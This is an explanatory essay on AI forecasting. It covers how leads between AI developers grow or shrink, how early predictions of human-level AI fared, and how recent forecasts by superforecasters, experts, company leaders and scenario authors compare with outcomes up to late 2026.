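Whether this makes a lead grow depends on whether the followers can speed up in the same way. Suppose one company is three months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to double its pace of research. Three months later, a competitor builds equally good AI and doubles its pace too. The leader's advantage has grown from three months' worth of ordinary progress to six, but the competitor still reaches every milestone three months after the leader. Now suppose the competitor has too few chips to make use of its AI and stays at the old pace. Each year, it falls behind by another year's worth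 of ordinary progress.

There were signs of both in autumn 2026. Huxiu notes that the best American score rose by seven points in just over a month, while the best Chinese score rose by one. But Google, which has plenty of chips, closed most of its gap in the same autumn that METR found Anthropic had doubled its pace. So far, AI's help with research seems to be separating companies with enough computing power from those without it, but it has not visibly separated the top three from one another.

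A large enough difference in ability could matter even if the gap in time stays the same. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher and a three-month lead might use those months to buy up chips or hire its competitors' staff, though we can't tell how likely that is from any of the rankings.

### What widens it

Falling costs mostly help developers behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra in November at about 15% of the cost per task, less than three months after Astra's release. A developer that can't afford to reach a given level first may be able to afford it a year later. But not all developers benefit equally. Huxiu points out that Z.AI's GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task, five times as much as Sol, and scores 15 points lower.

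Some companies publish their models' weights, so a newcomer with enough hardware can run and modify one of these models instead of training its own. Cloutier and colleagues think that two such Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding jobs that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. That makes them serious competitors for customers, but downloading one doesn't make a company a contender for AGI, because in late October the best models with published weights scored only 32, 26 points behind the leader. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, which would let newcomers start from a model that scores 46.

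Developers can also copy a model without its weights by training their own on its answers, which is known as distillation. On 22 July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, and the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Experts had doubts, which the timing gives some support. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and by 17 July Artificial Analysis (2026) had tested Kimi K3 and found it within three points of Fable 5. Moonshot would have had less than six weeks to collect the answers and train on them.

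Distillation requires a better model to copy, so it can help a developer keep up with the leader but not overtake it. It also works only on models that the copier can use. If Anthropic kept an AGI to itself, nobody outside the company could distil it.

Theft doesn't have that limit. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company built a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the weights too. With the weights, China could run the same AI almost at once, in as many copies as its chips allowed, but with only the recipe it would have to train the AI first. The theft would come too late for China to be first to a Superhuman AI Researcher, but it could add a contender for the next milestone, AGI.

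Staff also carry knowledge from one company to another, usually legally. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Sutskever left OpenAI before starting Safe Superintelligence. This is the only force widening the field that has already produced a new leader. But Anthropic needed about five years to become one, and it now spends about $40 billion a year on computing. A company founded by researchers in 2027 is therefore unlikely to build the first AGI if it arrives by 2028, but could well do so if it takes until the mid-2030s.

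## What became of early predictions of human-level AI?

Several founders of AI research wrongly expected human-level AI before 2000. One of them, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, expected it by the mid-1980s, half a century earlier than an AGI built in the mid-2030s. Sceptics often cite these failed predictions against today's forecasts. They show that well-informed people have been badly overconfident about AI, but they are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

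### Deadlines that have passed

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, contains no date for human-level AI, though accounts of early overoptimism often start with the workshop. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wanted ten people to spend two months working from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one problem, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. This prediction is too vague to score, though it took more than 60 years to build machines that use language well.

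Simon made the much bolder prediction that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and the prediction failed either way.

Muehlhauser points out that Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, so Simon may not have meant anything like HLMI. This excuses only part of the mistake, because his claim about what machines would be capable of still covered all work, including work for which employers might prefer people. He had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the reigning champion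 until 1997.

I. J. Good, the mathematician who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, changed his predicted date several times. In 1959 he guessed 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", better than any person at every intellectual activity, within the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates have passed without such a machine. But the 1965 statement was about probability, and about four in ten events correctly given a 60% chance don't happen.

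The shortest deadline may be a misquotation. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as predicting that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being". Other researchers told Darrach that this was optimistic and asked for 15 years. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article appeared, and decades later he still called the quotation "made up".

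Darrach was a careless reporter. He gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, and he claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the Moon for months without direction from Earth, although it could barely navigate a straight corridor. Minsky's memory may not be reliable either. He recalled agreeing at the time with John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. In 1967 Minsky wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". That was too optimistic, even if Darrach invented the forecast of three to eight years.

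*Timeline of AI timelines* gives 2010 as the target date of a forecast the roboticist Hans Moravec made in 1988. According to Muehlhauser, Moravec got his dates by extending the trend in computing power until it reached his estimate for the brain. By 2010 the fastest supercomputers performed more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the brain, but no one had built an AGI.

### Predictions still open

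Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had already remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added a range: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The thirty years ended in 2023, but four years of his range remain. His prediction also covered superhuman intelligence that came from computer networks, links between brains and computers, or biology.

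Ray Kurzweil's best-known prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. It may already have come true, since judges in a 2025 test usually took GPT-4.5 for the human. A long test with expert judges would be much harder to pass, and Kurzweil's deadline for that is still three years away. Passing either test would not make a system an AGI by most current definitions.

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg (2009), who co-founded DeepMind soon afterwards, put the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI at 2025 and the mean of his forecast at 2028, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. People who quote him as predicting 2028 are quoting the mean. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that such a narrow range needed an explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg's most likely year has passed, but his range has ten years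 left, so nobody can yet say whether it was too narrow.

| Forecaster | When made | Prediction | Date given | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1960 or 1965 | Machines can do any human work | 1980 or 1985 | Failed |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Didn't happen |
| Minsky | 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Failed |
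| Minsky, according to Darrach | 1970 | Average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Failed, but he denied making it |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level machine | 2010 | Failed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 onwards | Computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Met or open, depending on the test |
| Legg | 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | 2018 to 2036 | Open |

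### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

A few famous forecasters are not a fair sample, so researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, searched the literature for more predictions. They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed these predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction in the collection to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. He did not adjust dates for partial AI or superintelligence, because the collection had about equal numbers of each. He used his judgement to date vague phrases such as "during this century". The collection includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, though he wrote in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stood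 by it.

Two experts' predicted dates were often 50 years apart. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, made in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). The two groups were so similar that Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing.

That conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. It did have a column for how the person had reached the prediction. One possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a layperson's reliance on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups because they had given reasons only some of the time. Armstrong and Sotala accepted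 the correction.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the people actually did:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, also cleaned the data, cutting the 95 entries to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and predictions that weren't about general AI. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date among predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though both groups are small.

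The correction removes the evidence that experts predict no differently from anyone else. It doesn't show that they predict more accurately, since people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

In an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Taken literally, the joke implies that forecasters predict the same wait whenever they make their forecasts. If they all predicted the same arrival year instead, later forecasts would give shorter waits.

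AI Impacts found almost no relationship between the year a prediction was made and the length of the predicted wait (a correlation of 0.13). Its *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also reports similar waits in forecasts made before and after 2000. Both findings fit the joke, but most of the predictions were made within a decade or two, which is too short a period for a clear test. The six predictions made before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time, so the earliest forecasters were probably more optimistic than the later ones.

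Even if forecasts always put AGI the same number of years away, that needn't be a sign of bias. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it won't arrive within 20 years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so their median is 20 years away. If AGI hasn't arrived a decade later and they have learned nothing new, their median is still 20 years away. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) found weak evidence that people favour dates about 20 years ahead, and little evidence that bias was the reason.

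A related theory is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts found practically no correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI.

The joke that human-level AI always stays the same number of years away doesn't fit newer forecasts well. In the large surveys of AI researchers, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023. For narrower tasks, Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 and 2022 answers for 32 milestones and found that the typical predicted date had moved three years later, half the six-year shift the joke implies.

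### Does being wrong before mean being wrong now?

Whether the first AGI arrives in 2027 or 2090, every prediction of an earlier date will have been wrong. The failed predictions of Simon and Minsky are therefore not, by themselves, evidence for one date over the other, though they can reduce trust in forecasters.

Suppose a reader puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 10%, and forecasters they half trust put it at 70%. Averaging the two gives 40%. If the failure of early predictions persuades the reader to give the forecasters a weight of only one fifth, the combined estimate falls to 22%. Giving them even less weight would move it closer to 10%, but never below. A reader who started at 90% would move up after losing trust in the same forecasters. Past failures therefore don't fully justify expecting a late date, because the sceptic still needs a reason for the starting estimate.

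A list of expired AGI dates is also one-sided, because until AGI exists, a predicted date can turn out to be too early but not too late. Predictions about narrower tasks can be wrong in either direction. In the 2016 survey, researchers' median date for AI proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals was 2066. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026, 40 years earlier. By Alexander's count in 2023, the survey's dates had been too early for six milestones and too late for six others.

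The same problem affects another of Armstrong and Sotala's findings. The 15 predictions in their collection that had already failed had much the same spread of waits as the whole collection, so they inferred that recent predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts objected that predictions with short waits fail first. If three people in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000 had predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years respectively, six of the nine predictions would have failed by the end of 2010: three 10-year predictions, two 20-year and one 30-year. The failed predictions would have a shorter average wait than the full nine, even though people predicted the same waits each time.

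If failed predictions have the same spread as the whole collection, older forecasters probably had different habits from newer ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. But the evidence is mixed, because the direct comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 showed little difference. Long-range forecasts can't yet help settle the question, since a 2023 forecast of AGI in 2047 can't be scored until then unless AGI arrives sooner.

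Famous predictions are an even more selective sample, because people remember bold ones. AI Impacts found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did. Of the 65 predictions in the cleaned collection, 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and one series of interviews.

A survey of 67 computer scientists in 1972, two years after the *Life* article, gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Of those who answered, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. Most were too optimistic, but the last group, which is rarely quoted, has been right so far.

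The Singularity Institute's search found only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them Moravec's. Muehlhauser concludes that the AI boom of the 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that gave advice in one narrow field. Older researchers, who remembered the 1960s, warned during the boom that expectations were too high.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the most successful early sceptic, had no long list of failed predictions to cite. In a 1965 report for RAND he criticised the programming methods of the time, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. His success is a good argument for judging forecasts by the methods they rely on. Today's closest equivalent to his criticism is the objection that models can't learn on the job, which doesn't depend on early predictions such as Simon's.

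### What measured trends add

Simon and Minsky had no measurements to support their dates. They also got almost no feedback, and Simon had to wait 20 years to find out that he was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala identify feedback as one of the most important conditions for good expert judgement.

A forecast based on a trend can be checked much sooner. In 2009 Legg predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. The record in 2020 was about 4.4 × 10¹⁷, and a machine passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. His date was about two years too early, but speeds had grown several-hundredfold, so this part of his reasoning was sound.

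But his forecast of AGI also required someone to find the right algorithms, and nobody could tell from the trend when that would happen. Moravec's forecast had the same problem. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", steady work that people can schedule fairly well, from "insight", which they can't. A forecast that predicts AI from faster computers alone assumes that only grind remains, and many of the forecasters in the collection never argued for that assumption. The Dartmouth group had explicitly rejected it, writing in 1955 that the main obstacle was the programs rather than the machines.

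Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians proved it in November 2026 with the help of AI. Nobody could have predicted that date from the trends available in 2012. If AI can now supply some of the missing insights, forecasters may be able to treat more of the remaining work as grind, though a proof is easier to check than a new way of learning.

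Current forecasts use better data than Moravec's did, because METR measures what AI can do, while he measured only one of the inputs. A forecaster who extends METR's trend can also find out within months if it stops holding. But the point on the trend that would count as human-level AI is still a guess, as it was for Moravec, and predicting the trend correctly in the early years does not test that guess. Sarma and colleagues add that too few of the field's forecasts have resolved to show whether its probabilities are reliable.

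## How accurate have recent AI forecasts been?

Most people who have forecast AI progress since 2020 have underestimated it. The main exceptions are the heads of AI companies, who have overestimated it. Nearly all the evidence comes from forecasts of test scores, revenue and other things that could be checked within a few years, because most forecasts of AGI itself are for dates that have not yet arrived.

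### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The tournament rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It involved 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and there were 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). An earlier post by Hadshar and the institute instead gives the numbers as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

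By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
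| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries, so the Olympiad result proves little by itself. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' numbers and 1 in 500 by the experts'. The combined result would then be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'.

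But better language models contributed to all four outcomes, so the outcomes are far from independent. If the Olympiad medal could only have happened alongside the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the medal, which the experts put at 8.6% and the other group at 2.3%. The results would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts did worse. Climate experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast change in their own field, which would explain why the experts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

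Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. Many questions were easy for these rules because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the result gives some support to trend-based forecasts of AI, at least over two or three years.

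### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of actual progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

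Many of his examples come from LEAP, which he joined as a forecaster in August 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
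| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist missed by even more. Even the most optimistic superforecasters probably underestimated the pace of progress on LiveCodeBench Pro. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the top quarter of them expected a score of at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030. If Todd's figures are for the same problems, AI had almost reached that level by the end of 2025.

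The time-horizon result is closer than the table suggests. In spring 2026, the panel's median forecasts for December were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). METR had already measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, about 28 years early, though formal validation could take several years. He had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his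 forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he wasn't sure the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line, but they usually follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

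The second lesson is hard to apply because an S-curve's forecast can change a lot with its starting point. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% in early December 2024 and about 41% a year later. An S-curve through those two points gives about 90% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI's o3 scored 24% later in December 2024, and an S-curve that starts from that score gives only 55%. Forecasters using an S-curve still had to decide whether o3's jump was a one-off.

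### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

One problem with Todd's scoring is that he did it in October 2026, two months before the end-of-year forecasts came due. A record score can only go up, so a forecast that is too low can fail early, while one that is too high can't fail until 31 December. As Todd says, his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may be too high, but it didn't count as a miss in October. Lists of expired AGI dates have the opposite bias, because they can only contain dates that were too early.

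The groups also answered different kinds of questions. Superforecasters gave numbers for particular tests, while company leaders made broad statements about what AI would be able to do. It is easy to find examples of superforecasters guessing too low and company leaders claiming too much, but ranking the groups properly would require asking them all the same questions at the same time. The 2022 tournament did this for superforecasters and experts, but its results include no forecasts from company leaders.

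Most of the items Todd scored are test results and revenue, which have been growing very quickly. He also mentions one slow-moving subject, AI's effect on GDP and employment. Most forecasters expected no large effects by now, and they were right.

Forecasters who follow AI closely did much better on test scores than Todd's headline implies. In the AI Digest survey from around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their medians with the results:

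| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents' forecasts were nearly exact on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Their FrontierMath forecast was higher than the one Todd made more than half a year later for the end of 2026. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated how many Americans would name computers and technological change as the country's biggest problem.

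Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had been too optimistic about almost every test except FrontierMath and far too pessimistic about revenue. She predicted revenue of about $17 billion, and the actual figure was $30.5 billion. Part of that error may be due to the survey, which gave participants a starting figure of about $4.5 billion when the real one was probably about $6.4 billion.

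In January 2026 Cotra published new forecasts, including a list of five things AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of the year. One was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture in October clearly passed that standard. Cotra had expected to be wrong about roughly one of the five, so one miss doesn't make her overconfident.

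Almost everyone underestimated AI revenue and, in 2026, AI's progress in mathematics. Expert panels also underestimated AI's test scores in 2025, but the people watching AI most closely generally did not.

### Company leaders

The website AI Forecast Ledger records prominent predictions about AI and grades them. In AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), as it stood on 4 September, five of 11 predictions had been settled and only one had come true. Three of the four misses belong to company leaders:

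- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

(The fourth is Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists.) The site chooses "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be bolder than average, so their 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general. Its verdicts match Todd's conclusion that the leaders predicted progress too early. But the site marks a prediction "missed" whether it comes true three months late or never, so the verdicts don't show how far off the leaders were.

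Whether Amodei's prediction was accurate depends on what he meant. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. If he meant all the code in the world, he was wrong in September 2025 and is probably still wrong. If he meant code at companies that had embraced AI, he was just too early, since Arvind Narayanan, who is no AI enthusiast, says AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Todd's rule would extend the deadline to September 2026, and on this narrower reading the prediction roughly met it.

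Musk's prediction is harder to defend under Todd's rule. If "smarter than any human" means better than the best person at everything, the prediction was false at the end of 2025 and still false a year later, when six leading models couldn't meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Even a more generous reading fails for 2025. AI's most celebrated result that year was the Olympiad gold medal, but Google DeepMind's system won it with 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold, so every student who won gold scored at least as high.

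Whether Altman's forecast came true is a matter of judgement. AI 2027 also said that in 2025 AI would "function more like employees", at least in programming and research, and its self-assessment graded that passage as fairly accurate. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is some evidence for that grade, as it was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. Whether that amounts to joining the workforce depends on whether one agent in one profession is enough.

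The only prediction the site counts as correct has a similar weakness. The site credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, with predicting the Olympiad medal because he had bet on it against Paul Christiano. But someone can bet on an outcome they think unlikely if the odds are good, so the bet shows only that Yudkowsky thought a medal more likely than Christiano did.

### Scenarios and yearly predictions

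Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", which he published in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described the next five years of AI year by year. When Astral Codex Ten introduced AI 2027 in April 2025, Scott Alexander wrote of the earlier post, "He got it all right", and then listed the exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

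In two of these three misses, events happened earlier than he had predicted. Alexander's grade is informal, though, and he gave it before the last part of the forecast had come due. He had also helped to write AI 2027. There is a selection effect as well, since people remember this post among the many from 2021 because it did well.

*AI 2027* has been graded more carefully, but by people who helped write it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real events with the pace in the story. In the story, a company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after *AI 2027* was published. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so on this item events moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

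Over all the numerical predictions, they put the pace at roughly 65% in February 2026. With more data in July, their preliminary figure was 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. The results for single items vary widely:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, when the story had 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the story's $18 billion.
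- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.
- AI's help with research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had overestimated how much it was helping when they started.

The overall figure also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo average. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75% (the median is 84%). They consider the second method worse.

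In the story, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen from August 2027 to December 2028. The February estimate also included an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, which moved the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

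Stretching the calendar like this assumes that the rest of the story will be off by the same factor as the beginning. But the predictions for 2025 are mostly about ordinary progress, while the early date depends on AI taking over AI research in 2027. A score of 75% on the first part is decent evidence that the authors understand current trends, but it hardly tests their prediction about that takeover.

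The investor Nathan Benaich makes predictions in his annual State of AI Report and grades them a year later. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) mentions some of his past successes, such as predicting that Nvidia would fail to buy the chip designer Arm. Lee gives the full result for last year's ten predictions, of which two were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. Benaich counts a prediction as right only if every condition in it came true.

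A Chinese laboratory reached first place in a major ranking, as he had predicted. His prediction about scientific discoveries was only partly right, because AI made progress towards them but there was no agreement that it had made one by itself from start to finish. His prediction about AI agents that shop for people was wrong, because they reached neither 5% of large retailers' online sales nor $5 billion in advertising. Agents do now buy things, so he could have called the prediction a success if he had left out those two numbers.

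Benaich's score depends heavily on how "partly right" is counted. He scored two out of ten if it counts as wrong, 4.5 if it counts as half a point, and seven if it counts as right. His list for the coming year ends with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition, and Lee objects that nobody will be able to grade that prediction.

### Does short-range accuracy carry over to AGI dates?

So far, the people who forecast 2025 most accurately don't seem to agree on when AGI will arrive. If they did, their date would deserve extra weight. Epoch AI found that among AI Digest's volunteers, those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

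The Forecasting Research Institute also found practically no correlation in the 2022 tournament between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the chance of catastrophes by 2100. The finding doesn't cover their views on AGI dates, and only some of the 38 questions were about AI. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about trusting people's long-range forecasts because their short-range ones were accurate.

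One reason is that a forecaster can be right about AI's test scores and still be wrong about what they mean, which is the point Lifland and Erdil disagreed on. Many tests now stop being useful within a year or two because AI gets nearly everything right, but none of the resolved forecasts in the tables above covers whether an AI with a perfect score can run a department.

AI's test scores usually improve faster than its usefulness, but AI revenue beat the forecasts by more than most test scores did. However, shopping agents fell short of Benaich's thresholds, and AI has still had no large effect on GDP or employment. AI has become useful faster than people expected in programming and more slowly in some other areas, and most definitions of AGI require it to be capable in both.

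Whether forecasts are too high or too low also depends on the type of question. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of an earlier Metaculus tournament found that forecasters had underestimated progress on tests but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Since then, forecasters have underestimated revenue. Nobody knows which of these types of question is most like predicting when AGI will be built.

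Many of the errors may also share a single cause. Todd attributes many of his misses to giving too little weight to the faster trend since 2024. If other forecasters made the same mistake, dozens of low forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue may amount to one error about one trend. If that trend slowed in 2027, the same forecasters could all overestimate progress at once.

The best evidence will come from the tournament's remaining questions, several of which resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. According to Hadshar, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. Another is when a single system will pass a list of tests much like the "strong" Metaculus list, but with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among AI experts. Only five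 AI experts answered the first question and nine the second, so the outcomes will test the forecasts of very few experts.

### How much to correct for past errors

Readers could start by correcting each group's forecasts for its past errors. Under Todd's rule, the wait should be one to three times as long as a company leader predicts. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis predicted AGI in two to three years, which becomes two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035.

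There is no similar factor for expert panels, but suppose that AI reaches every milestone in half the time they expect. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Halving those 24 years would move the median to 2038 and shrink the gap between Hassabis's forecast and the panel's from more than 20 years to as little as three.

That correction is probably too large for the panel. Its members had already seen many of their forecasts fail when they gave the 2050 date, and some will have adjusted for it. Correcting those members' forecasts again would make them worse. Todd says his own forecasts improved after he corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025. It also isn't clear that an error about test scores implies any error about a date that depends on robots, judgement or learning on the job.

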